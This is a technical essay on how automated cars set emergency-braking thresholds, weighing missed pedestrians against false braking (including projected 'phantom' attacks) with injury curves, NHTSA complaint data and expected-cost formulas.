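# Cautious braking and phantom objects: dividing error tolerance when an attacker can choose the error

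## How a car decides to brake for something it is unsure of

Many modern cars can brake automatically. Software detects people, vehicles and other objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and other software determines whether the car should slow down or stop. These systems can fail to brake for a pedestrian, or brake for one who isn't there. Engineers can make either mistake rarer by changing how much evidence the car needs before it brakes, but this usually makes the other more common. Someone therefore has to decide how much of each to tolerate, which is harder when an attacker can cause the mistakes on purpose.

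Suppose a car is driving through a town at night at 50 km/h, with another car one second behind it. Its front camera detects a faint upright shape in the lane about 40 m ahead, which the car will reach in just under three seconds. The shape could be a person in dark clothing or an image of a person that someone is projecting onto the road.

The figures in this running case are illustrative. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car braking at its full 8 m/s² stops in 13.9²/(2 × 8), or about 12 m, once the brakes act. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) simulates an emergency brake with 0.2 s of dead time and then a 0.15 s rise towards full force, which would add 4 to 5 m here. Each further 0.1 s of delay before braking adds 1.4 m. The car behind follows at a gap of 13.9 m. If both cars brake equally hard, its driver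 must react within one second to avoid hitting the car in front.

### From sensor to brakes

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) gives the settings of a complete emergency braking system that was run in simulated traffic. The settings show how many thresholds a faint shape has to pass before a car responds to it.

The chain starts with a detector, a neural network that examines each camera frame, draws boxes around likely objects and gives each box a confidence score. Hiratsuka and colleagues keep boxes that score above 0.5. A score of 0.5 means an even chance that the object is real only if someone has calibrated the score, so that about half of the detections scored 0.5 are real objects. Scores also fall with distance. *RobMOT* (2024), a paper on following objects in lidar data, points out that score thresholds meant to remove ghost objects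 work badly for distant and partly hidden objects.

 A strict score threshold therefore tends to discard real pedestrians at the range where the car still has room to brake gently.

The system then projects each box onto the road and ignores anything more than 1.3 m to either side of the planned path. Narrowing that corridor reduced needless braking but also contributed to collisions. In one set of 150 simulated scenes, six of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions involved obstacles about 2 m off to the side that entered the corridor too late or not at all.

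The software then links detections from successive frames into a track, a running record of one object's identity and estimated velocity. This is the stated purpose of *multi_object_tracker* in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Trackers commonly treat a new track as tentative, confirm it after enough detections and delete it after enough misses, as MathWorks' *Joint Probabilistic Data Association Multi Object Tracker* sets out. Requiring confirmation filters out momentary false detections, while keeping a track through a few empty frames helps avoid losing a real object. Designers differ widely on how many misses to allow. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses, in a scenario where five more misses mean hitting a stopped car. Hiratsuka and colleagues require at least six samples within one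 second, at ten frames a second, and restart the count after a single miss. Collecting six samples takes half a second, during which the car in the running case covers 7 m.

A persistence rule requires the car to detect an object for a set time or number of frames before it brakes hard. For example, Autoware's *Collision Detector* by default requires 0.2 s of continuous detection to raise an alarm and five clear seconds to release it.

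Confirmed tracks usually reach the planner, the software that decides whether to drive on, slow or stop, as a list of objects. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes errors in an object's state (its speed, for example), its class and its existence. The problem with the faint shape is whether it exists.

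The last threshold concerns urgency. In the system of Hiratsuka and colleagues, the emergency brake computes the deceleration that the car would need to avoid the object:

a = c² / (2g), with g = d − 2.5 m − 0.4 s × c

Here d is the distance to the object, c is the closing speed, and g is the distance left for braking after subtracting a safety gap and a delay. The system brakes when the computed deceleration a exceeds 3 m/s² or when g reaches zero. It brakes at 1.2 times a, but never below 3 or above 8 m/s². For a stationary pedestrian in the running example, the car would start braking at about 40 m, at 3.6 m/s². If the camera first sees the pedestrian at 40 m and the track takes another half second to establish, the car starts braking at 33 m and must brake at about 4.6 m/s². Below roughly 22 m, it must brake fully.

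The braking threshold, the strength of evidence above which the car brakes, thus depends on several settings together. If an object fails even one of them, the car acts as if it were not there. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes a controller that can choose no braking, light braking or maximum braking, and that never brakes without a detection.

### Why one threshold trades one error for the other

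A missed detection is a real object that the car's perception fails to report, or reports too late to act on. A false detection is a reported object that is not there or is no hazard. False braking is braking that follows from a false detection or from needless caution about a harmless object. When Hiratsuka and colleagues tried looser settings, their system braked needlessly in 29 of 46 sampled trouble-free drives, mostly for real cars parked at the kerb, because the corners of their bounding boxes stuck out into the lane.

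*Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of the trade-off. On the test vehicle, a golf cart, radar finds a possible obstacle and the system then checks the matching patch of the camera image. It measures the share of pixels that lie on an edge and accepts the obstacle as real if that share reaches a threshold. One researcher labelled 317 patches by hand, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without, and the team compared two thresholds.

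| Threshold | Obstacles accepted | Obstacles missed | Non-obstacles rejected | Non-obstacles accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 158 | 1 | 78 | 80 |
| 0.080 | 130 | 29 | 134 | 24 |

With the same camera, images and scoring method, raising the threshold removed 56 false detections but added 28 missed ones. Some real obstacles have fewer edges than some empty stretches of road, so no threshold completely separates the two.

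The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every possible threshold by plotting the share of real obstacles the system accepts against the share of non-obstacles it wrongly accepts. At the lower threshold, the system accepts 99% of obstacles and 51% of non-obstacles. At the higher one, it accepts 82% and 15%. Changing the threshold moves the system along the curve, while a better sensor or detector can raise the whole curve. The area under this curve is 0.898, which means that a randomly chosen obstacle patch scores higher than a randomly chosen non-obstacle patch about 90% of the time.

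Akula and colleagues chose the lower threshold for their vehicle. It braked in all 33 staged threats, but also in all three staged sessions with no threat. Three sessions are too few to estimate a rate, and the patches came from a deliberately balanced sample, so the table doesn't show how often the vehicle would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary trip. The rates also vary with conditions. In the evening, street lights and reflections added edges, and only 27% of the patches the system accepted contained an obstacle, compared with 77% in controlled daytime tests.

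Lidar detectors show the same pattern. In *Safe Perception* (2022), lowering a detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced missed objects from 90 to 20 but increased false alarms from 9 to 115. Most of the objects it still missed at lower thresholds were partly hidden. *Safe Perception* judges that these misses should not cause a safety issue, so the number of misses can overstate the danger.

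Braking involves a trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. Hiratsuka and colleagues replayed 41 drives that had ended in a front collision and 62 without incident. Their loosest settings braked at least a second before impact in 36 of the 41 collision drives, but braked needlessly in 38 of the 62 others. The strictest settings braked that early in only 24 collision drives, and needlessly in 15 of the others. The team deployed a version in between, which braked that early in 29 and needlessly in 19. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which these results don't measure.

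### Emergency braking and the driverless planner

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a driver-assistance function that brakes by itself when a collision seems imminent. A US standard, amended by NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires AEB on all new light vehicles. Because a human is driving, AEB can wait until late to brake. The driver can often override it, and Transport Canada lists turning the steering wheel as one way to do so.

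A car that brakes late has to brake hard. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that manufacturers therefore tune AEB for very few false detections and accept more missed ones, because a sudden stop for a ghost vehicle frightens the driver and invites a collision from behind. Braking earlier and more gently would make false detections less dangerous, so the car could react to weaker evidence. Simulations by Hiratsuka and colleagues give some support to the worry about hard stops. Adding the emergency brake cut scenes with at-fault collisions from 35 to 12 out of 150, but scenes in which another car hit the test car from behind rose from 15 to 25. The contest they had entered did not count those rear-end collisions as the test car's fault.

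A driverless car's planner is always in charge, and it can ease off 60 m from a possible obstacle while it gathers more evidence. ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*, a catalogue page for one of Autoware's planning components, describes software that places a stopping point before an obstacle and cancels the stop if it would need strong braking. A separate module handles sudden emergencies, and its documentation, Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, warns that detecting obstacles further away may also increase unnecessary activations. Pan and colleagues describe a similar division in which the main system acts first on any conflict it can detect in time, and an independent channel with its own lidar brakes as a last resort.

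The driverless car has no person to catch its mistakes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) investigated a death that shows how much a design can rely on such a person. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 s before impact. Uber's engineers had added a feature to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. It held back any planned braking for one second while it alerted the human safety driver, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. She began to brake after the car had hit the pedestrian. In the running case, the car would travel 13.9 m during a one-second wait, more than the 12 m it needs to stop.

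### What an attacker changes

A phantom is an apparent object with no physical body, such as a projected figure, a displayed sign or a mirror image in laser data. In a phantom attack, someone causes a false detection to make the car brake or stop. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) did this to a Tesla with a projected pedestrian in *Phantom of the ADAS*. The attacker doesn't have to break into the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) places the attack in the scene itself, before the camera captures anything, and notes that the detection model processes its input correctly.

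A hiding attack aims to cause the opposite error, a missed detection, so that the car does not brake. The object need not stay hidden for long. In the highway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead vanished from the car's perception for more than 0.4 s and then reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. At the speed of the running case, a car travels about 8 m in 0.6 s.

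Ordinary errors occur at some rate, which engineers can estimate by driving enough kilometres in enough conditions. An attacker chooses the place, the time and the kind of error, and this undermines the arithmetic behind many safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector wrongly reports a pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred, and that these errors are independent of each other. Three in a row then have a probability of one in a million, and a three-frame persistence rule looks excellent. A projector that stays on for a second supplies all ten frames. (Ordinary errors aren't fully independent either, since a parked car that confuses the detector in one frame will probably confuse it in the next.)

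The harm from false braking also depends on timing. On an empty road it jolts the passengers, and if the error happens at a random moment, the road behind will often be empty. An attacker at the kerb with a projector can wait until a second car is following one second behind.

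## Estimating the harm of a missed pedestrian and of false braking

To choose a braking threshold, an engineer needs to estimate the harm of each error. For a missed pedestrian, this is the chance that the car hits the person, multiplied by the expected injury at the speed of impact. For false braking, it is mainly the chance that someone runs into the car from behind, multiplied by the harm of that crash. Researchers have fairly good data on how badly a car injures a pedestrian at a given speed, but much of the evidence on false braking consists of complaints from drivers.

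### Risk to the pedestrian by impact speed

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated how the risk of death and injury rises with speed. They used 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a person aged 16 or over. The databases held too many severe crashes, so Monfort and Mueller weighted the cases to match the national pattern of injuries. In their results, the risk of death is 10% at 50 km/h, 25% at 59 km/h, 50% at 68 km/h and 75% at 77 km/h.

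For a pedestrian and vehicle that are average for the sample, their formula reduces to:

risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(3.28 − 0.123 × (v − 42.8)))

Here v is the impact speed in km/h. With these rounded coefficients, the formula gives about 8% at 50 km/h, slightly below their tabulated figure. The risk of serious or fatal injury starts to climb at much lower speeds, reaching 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. Monfort and Mueller quote 67% for 49 km/h in their discussion, but their formula gives about 53%, so the lower figure is safer to use.

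In the running case, a car that never detects the pedestrian hits them at 50 km/h. The risk of death is about 10%, and the risk of serious or fatal injury is slightly over half. If the car detects the pedestrian late, it hits them at a speed of √(v² − 2ad), where v is now in m/s, a is the deceleration and d is the distance over which it brakes. With 6 m of full braking instead of the 12 m it needs to stop, the car still hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. The risk of death drops below 2%, but the risk of serious or fatal injury is still about 24%. A delay of 0.43 s is enough to lose the other 6 m. A test therefore overstates deaths if it counts late detections as misses, and leaves out many serious injuries if it counts them as successes.

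The 10% figure is uncertain. According to Monfort and Mueller, an analysis of US crashes from the 1990s found that the risk reached 10% at 39 km/h, while recent German data put that speed at 56 km/h. Based on the US analysis, the risk at 50 km/h would be a little over 20%.

The risk also depends on the vehicle. Replacing the median car in the sample with the median pickup, whose bonnet edge is 33 cm higher, raised the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury from 29% to 60%. The estimated risk of death rose from 2.7% to 12%, but with so few crashes this difference was not statistically significant. Age also seems to raise the risk. The full formula gives a 75-year-old about twice the average risk of death at 50 km/h, again with a wide margin of error. The curve does not cover children, which is a serious gap when setting tolerances for a car that will drive past schools.

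When AEB misses a pedestrian, the car doesn't always hit them, because the person may step clear or the driver may brake. Field results include these cases, so they show roughly what AEB achieves in practice. Monfort and Mueller cite a 2022 study by Cicchino in which vehicles with pedestrian AEB had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes than vehicles without it. They also cite a 2019 theoretical assessment by Haus and colleagues in which high-performing systems could cut pedestrian deaths by 84% to 87%. The two studies measured different outcomes, but the gap between their results suggests that the systems on the road failed to react, or reacted too late, to many people whom a better system could have saved.

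### Whether the car behind can stop

Suppose the faint shape in the running case was a projection and the car brakes fully for it. The figures are again illustrative. The car stops within 12 m, in 1.7 s. The driver behind takes 1.75 s to react, covers 24.3 m in that time, and then brakes at the same 8 m/s². Both cars need the same 12 m once their brakes act, so the car behind needs a gap of about 24 m to stay clear, but it has only 13.9 m. It hits the stationary car at about 46 km/h, having barely started to brake.

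That speed can't be read off the pedestrian curve, because a seat, a belt and a body shell protect people inside a car, and if the two cars weigh the same, each changes speed by only about half the closing speed. Estimating occupants' injuries requires a separate risk curve for rear-end crashes.

Now let the car brake for the same projection at 3 m/s². During the 1.75 s before the follower reacts, the car in front loses 5.25 m/s and the gap shrinks by 4.6 m. The follower then brakes at 8 m/s² and closes another 2.8 m before the speeds match. In total it loses about 7.4 m of its 13.9 m, and there is no crash. As long as the car in front is still moving when the speeds match, the general formula is:

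gap lost = a × b × t² / (2 × (b − a))

Here a is the deceleration of the car in front, b is that of the follower, and t is the follower's reaction time. The formula does not include the speed of travel. With the running case's gap and reaction time, and a follower that brakes at 8 m/s², the car in front can brake at up to about 4.3 m/s² without being hit. The harm of false braking therefore depends heavily on how hard the car brakes.

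The gentle case depends on how hard the driver behind brakes. If the car in front continues to a standstill and the follower only matches its 3 m/s², the follower again needs a gap of 24 m and crashes. To avoid this, it has to brake at about 4.5 m/s² or more. A driver who sees mild braking and an empty road ahead may be slow to brake that hard. A heavy lorry that can manage only 5 m/s² would lose 11.5 m of the gap and stay clear by about 2.4 m.

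Suppose a car has another vehicle one second behind it for a fifth of its driving time. The average harm of an accidental full stop would then be about a fifth of the harm of the crash above. If an attacker waits for a follower before causing the stop, the average harm would be about the full harm of that crash.

### What US drivers have reported

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, collects complaints from drivers and can demand a manufacturer's own records. It starts an investigation with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade that to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The table lists its main recent investigations of unexpected braking and one recall. Unless noted otherwise, the totals combine reports to NHTSA and to the manufacturer, without duplicates.

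| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Crashes alleged | Injury incidents alleged | Stage and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed, June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Almost 3 million | 1,294 (to NHTSA only) | 47 | 93 | Engineering analysis, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 |
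| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | 4 | Engineering analysis, 2024 |
| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13, and one report with a death | Engineering analysis, open in April 2026 |
| Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, 2027 | Over 6,000 | 8 | Not stated | 0 | Recall, November 2026 |

Of these cases, NHTSA's Tesla inquiry has by far the most reports and is the only one without a crash. The agency closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). Drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The fault arose while cruise control or one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was on, and NHTSA treated it as separate from AEB. Some of the records were consistent with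 Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

The follower calculation helps to explain why nobody crashed. Losing 15 mph over two seconds, the middle of both ranges, is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², close to the gentle case above. The harshest combination is 20 mph lost in one second. Even then, at 65 mph (105 km/h), a driver following one second behind who reacts after 1.75 s and then brakes fully would lose about 16 m of the 29 m gap. NHTSA similarly concluded from the reports that the cars behind did not lose enough distance to cause a collision. Drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, but a driverless car would have nobody to do that. The agency added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

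The AEB cases look worse. NHTSA had 278 complaints, six of them alleging a crash, when it opened its inquiry into the Honda CR-V and Accord with *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). By April 2024 it had 1,294, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Honda's records raised the totals to those in the table. NHTSA also widened the range of model years, and Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* put the number of vehicles at almost 3 million.

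The CR-V and Accord case has about twice as many injury incidents as crashes, so at least 46 of the 93 injury incidents involved no reported crash. In the Volkswagen case, NHTSA lists four injury incidents and one crash. Drivers evidently believe that hard braking can hurt the people inside the car even when nobody is behind it.

NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records a disagreement over whether the Honda Insight and Passport have a fault. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system and its limits. Many of those customers wrote that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. A dealer's failure to reproduce the braking is weak evidence against a fault, because a false detection can depend on the light, the road and the angle of approach.

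The truck case is the most serious. In *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), NHTSA counted 24 reports involving a crash among 347, or about 7%, compared with less than 1% for the Insight and Passport. The manufacturer, Daimler Truck, told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations are very short and reduce speed by about 5 mph. If most events are mild, the crashes probably come from a small number of harder or longer ones, and the average speed loss is then a poor guide to the harm. Fleets may also seldom report brief braking, which would inflate the share of reports with a crash.

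In the truck case, NHTSA's comparison of braking systems is more informative than the totals. Three generations of Daimler's own system drew claims at similar rates, but OnGuard, a system from another supplier, Wabco, drew significantly fewer on trucks of the same models and years. These trucks presumably encounter broadly similar roads and shadows, so the design probably explains the difference. The comparison does not show whether OnGuard achieves its lower rate by missing more real obstacles.

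The recall of 2027 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks has a much simpler cause. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* explains that the radar software failed to save its settings and reverted to a default position too far to the left. It could then mistake stationary or slow objects in the left lane for obstacles in the truck's path. Paccar, which makes both brands, estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks, or six or seven, had the fault. The company had already received eight reports.

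### What complaint counts cannot show

Complaints can't establish the rate of false braking, which is the number of false braking events divided by the distance driven with the system on, because they supply neither figure. The number of complaints also depends on who collects them. In the Tesla case, drivers sent 1,182 complaints to NHTSA, while the company's own records held 25,731, nearly 22 times as many.

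Publicity also affects the number of complaints. NHTSA counted 99 Tesla complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened the inquiry. Eleven weeks later, in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2022) counted 758. Tesla had released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March, so the cars are unlikely to have become more than twice as bad. The agency notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage. The number of cars also changed, from an estimated 416,000 in NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) to 695,000 when the inquiry closed. Complaints later declined, with 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. That decline could reflect better software, fading attention or drivers getting used to the braking.

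Companies hold most of the information that would settle such questions. NHTSA requested this kind of information from Daimler in *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter of 27 April. For each incident, NHTSA asked for the speeds at which braking began and ended, its duration, the maximum deceleration that the system commanded and the traffic conditions. It also asked for any required false positive rate and the system's ROC curve. With the speeds, decelerations and durations, an engineer could run the follower calculation on real events instead of an illustrative one.

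None of these cases is a known attack. The recorded explanations are shadows, a change of sensors and a wrong radar setting. But an attack would be hard to identify from complaints, because a driver whose car brakes for a briefly projected figure may see nothing in the lane and report sudden braking with no obstacle ahead, as the other drivers did. The counts are evidence of how much harm accidental false braking does, but not of how often someone causes it on purpose.

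### Robotaxis and rear-end crashes

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes, and these reports give a better record than complaints do. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, studied more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox over two years. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), another vehicle had rear-ended the driverless car in nearly half of them, about twice the share among human drivers. Cummings attributes many of these rear-end crashes to braking for objects that were not there. About half of all the crashes involved detecting a nonexistent object, while 10% came from failing to detect a real one. Land Line also reports that in March 2025 NHTSA was investigating Zoox over sudden braking that had led to rear-end collisions.

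A large share of rear-end crashes can mean either that other drivers hit these cars unusually often or that the cars have few crashes of other kinds. Counting crashes per mile helps distinguish the two. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this for Waymo's driverless cars in *Rise of the machines*. They read the company crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

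The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. If all crashes fall to 32% of the human rate and crashes from behind fall only to 60%, the share of crashes from behind rises by a factor of 0.60/0.32, or about 1.9. That is close to the doubling Cummings found, even though the rate of crashes from behind is lower than for human drivers. The studies cover different companies, years and kinds of crash, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that a high share of crashes from behind does not prove that false braking is frequent.

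The lower rate doesn't rule out crashes caused by Waymo's false braking either. Teoh and colleagues measured the net effect, and a car that slows early and smoothly for real hazards gives the driver behind more warning, which could offset some crashes caused by needless stops. The result also applies only to Waymo's driverless cars on the slower roads they used. Cummings worries mainly about driverless trucks at motorway speed, where she expects a needless hard stop to make a truck jackknife.

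### Harm by speed, follower and road type

Per event, a faster road makes a missed pedestrian much worse but a false full stop only somewhat worse. A pedestrian's risk of death is about 1% at an impact speed of 30 km/h, 10% at 50 km/h and 80% at 80 km/h. If a car is following one second behind with a reaction time of 1.75 s, false full braking causes a rear-end crash at a closing speed of 30 km/h when both cars were travelling at 30 km/h, 46 km/h when they were travelling at 50 km/h, and 50 km/h when they were travelling at 80 km/h. The closing speed levels off because the car in front can lose only 14 m/s (50 km/h) before the follower starts to brake equally hard.

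The road also determines how often each event can occur. Town streets have more pedestrians, so the system has more chances to miss one. Rural crashes tend to involve higher speed limits and less light, and Monfort and Mueller note that these crashes cause more severe injuries. Monfort and Mueller also cite evidence that pedestrian AEB does not work on roads with limits of 80 km/h or more, where a miss does the most harm.

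The table combines the injury curve with the follower calculation. Its braking figures are illustrative and assume a reaction time of 1.75 s and a follower that can brake at 8 m/s². "Late detection" means the car has half its stopping distance left when it begins to brake.

| Error | Speed (30, 50 and 80 km/h) | Follower | Road type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed pedestrian, no braking | Risk of death about 1%, 10% and 80% | Makes no difference to the pedestrian | Most likely in towns; usually deadlier on rural roads |
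| Late detection, then full braking | Impact at 21, 35 and 57 km/h; risk of death below 1%, below 2% and nearly 20% | May also hit the braking car | Most likely where people step out at short range |
| False full braking, 8 m/s² | With a follower one second behind, rear impact at 30, 46 and 50 km/h | One second behind: crash. Two seconds behind: stops 3.5 m short at 50 km/h. No follower: a jolt, with some injuries alleged | In towns, cars often follow closely; on motorways, a heavy truck may lose control |
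| False gentle braking, 3 m/s² | With a follower one second behind, no crash; about 1, 6.5 and 15 m of the gap remain | Must brake harder than the car in front if that car continues to a stop | Resembles the Tesla highway reports, with no collisions identified |

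## Setting the braking threshold against ordinary errors

An engineer who has estimated how much harm each kind of error does can calculate how strong the evidence should be before the car brakes by comparing the expected harm of braking with the expected harm of driving on. This calculation assumes that nobody is causing the errors on purpose.

### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that the object is real, C_false the cost of braking for nothing, and C_miss the cost of not braking for a real object. If the car brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the braking is needless with probability 1 − p. If it drives on, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking therefore costs less when:

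p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold for any yes-or-no decision in which the two errors are not equally bad. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as false braking. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If the faint shape in the running case has one chance in 500 of being a person, the car should brake, even though the shape is almost certainly harmless. This is the formal argument for cautious planning. In Elkan's own example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

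Common detector settings imply a much smaller difference in harm between a missed object and a false alarm. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, write the same rule as p ≥ 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one missed object. If confidence scores were true probabilities, the score threshold of 0.5 in the emergency brake of Hiratsuka and colleagues would mean λ = 1, so that a false alarm counts as much as a miss. The default threshold of 0.25 in the software Taylor and colleagues use would mean λ = 3. On their data, the threshold that maximises the F1 score, a standard measure of detector quality, corresponds to a λ of about 1.8.

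The planner also needs to receive p. Taş and Stiller (2020) observe in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* that planners usually treat all objects on their list alike, which makes the planners overcautious about phantoms.

Both costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known set of loan data in which refusing a loan costs nothing if the applicant would have defaulted and one unit if the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The same mistake is easy to make with braking. If another car is one second behind, full braking leads to a rear-end crash whether or not the pedestrian is real. If R is the harm of that crash and M is the harm of hitting the pedestrian, then C_false is R, but C_miss is only M − R, because not braking avoids the rear-end crash. The threshold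 simplifies to R/M. Forgetting to subtract R hardly matters when M is 1,000 times R, but when M is five times R, it gives a threshold of 17% instead of the correct 20%.

The ratio of the harm from missing a real object to the harm from braking for a phantom also changes from moment to moment. A ratio of 1,000 may even be too low on an empty road, but it is hard to defend when another car is one second behind. An illustrative ratio of 20 puts the threshold at about 5%. A car that monitors the road behind it could therefore use a higher threshold when someone is following closely.

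### Allowing for how rare real objects are

A detector produces a score, and what that score implies about p depends on how rare real objects are. Let π be the share of candidates that are real, where a candidate is anything the system has to judge at this stage. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a real object produces the observed evidence than a non-object does. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the object is real, p/(1 − p), equal the likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π). The braking rule becomes:

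likelihood ratio > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as false braking and one candidate in 1,000 is real, the required likelihood ratio is 0.001 × 999, or about 1. The rarity of real objects cancels the difference in harm, so the car should brake when the evidence fits a real object better than a non-object. A probability threshold of 0.001 adds no extra caution here, because it equals the probability that a candidate is real before the car has any sensor data on it.

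Suppose, for illustration, that non-objects get scores centred on 0 and real objects get scores centred on 4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At score x, the likelihood ratio is e^(4x − 8), which equals 1 at x = 2. With a threshold of 2, the car misses 2.3% of real objects and accepts 2.3% of non-objects. The table compares this threshold with those of two engineers, one who forgets that real objects are rare and assumes that half of all candidates are real, and one who forgets the difference in harm between a miss and a false braking. The total harm is for a million candidates, of which 1,000 are real, and is measured in false brakings.

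| What the engineer allows for | Threshold | Real objects missed | Non-objects accepted | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost and rarity | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | About 45,000 |
| Cost only | 0.27 | 0.01% | 39% | About 392,000 |
| Rarity only | 3.73 | 39% | 0.01% | About 392,000 |

Either omission makes the total cost nearly nine times as high. Even the best threshold gives about 23 false brakings for every real object the car brakes for, because non-objects are so much more common. If that is unacceptable, the car needs better evidence. If better evidence moves the centre of the real objects' scores from 4 to 6, the best threshold becomes 3 and both error rates fall to 0.13%.

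The best threshold also depends on what share of a street's candidates are real. Where that share is 1%, the required likelihood ratio falls to about 0.1 and the threshold to 1.4. The car then misses 0.5% of real objects and accepts 7.8% of non-objects.

The golf cart data of Akula and colleagues illustrate the rule. Between their two thresholds lie 28 of the 159 obstacle patches (18%) and 56 of the 158 patches without an obstacle (35%), so the likelihood ratio for a patch in that band is about 0.5. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as false braking, the lower threshold is better as long as more than about one in 500 of the radar's candidates is a real obstacle. Their sample contains nearly equal numbers of patches with and without obstacles, so it can't show whether the actual share is that high.

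Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when the share of real objects differs between the training data and the road. It multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. Suppose a detector learned from data in which half the candidates were real, and it reports a correct probability of 0.9 for that mix. Where only one candidate in 1,000 is real, the corrected probability is about 0.009. This is still about nine times the threshold of 0.001, so the car should brake. The correction works only if real objects and non-objects each look the same on the road as they did in the training data.

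### Which errors count

The error rates in these formulas should refer to braking decisions, because many detection errors don't affect any decision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines a safety-critical miss as a dangerous situation that the sensing system classifies as harmless, and a safety-critical ghost as a harmless situation that it classifies as dangerous. Here, a situation is dangerous when the car no longer has a safe distance from another road user and has to respond, for example by braking.

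In the running case, the car needs about 17 m to stop, including the distance it travels while the brakes build up force. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame at 40 m, the car travels another 1.4 m and still has ample room to stop. Misses become critical once they have used up the spare 23 m, which takes about 1.7 s. A car that waits that long has to brake hard, which is worse for the driver behind. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, similarly argues that missing an object 50 m off the side of the road should not count as a sensing failure, because the car would not have responded to it.

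A small measurement error can matter more than a missed object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. An error of 5 m in the vehicle's position is only about 3% of the distance, but it can determine whether the vehicle appears to be beside the road or in the lane, where the car would have to brake at 3 m/s² or more. They therefore judge the sensing system by whether the action it leads to is nearly as good as the best action for the true scene. For ordinary errors, they allow a small loss of quality and a small probability that the loss will be larger. For safety-critical errors, they aim for a probability of one in a billion per hour of driving.

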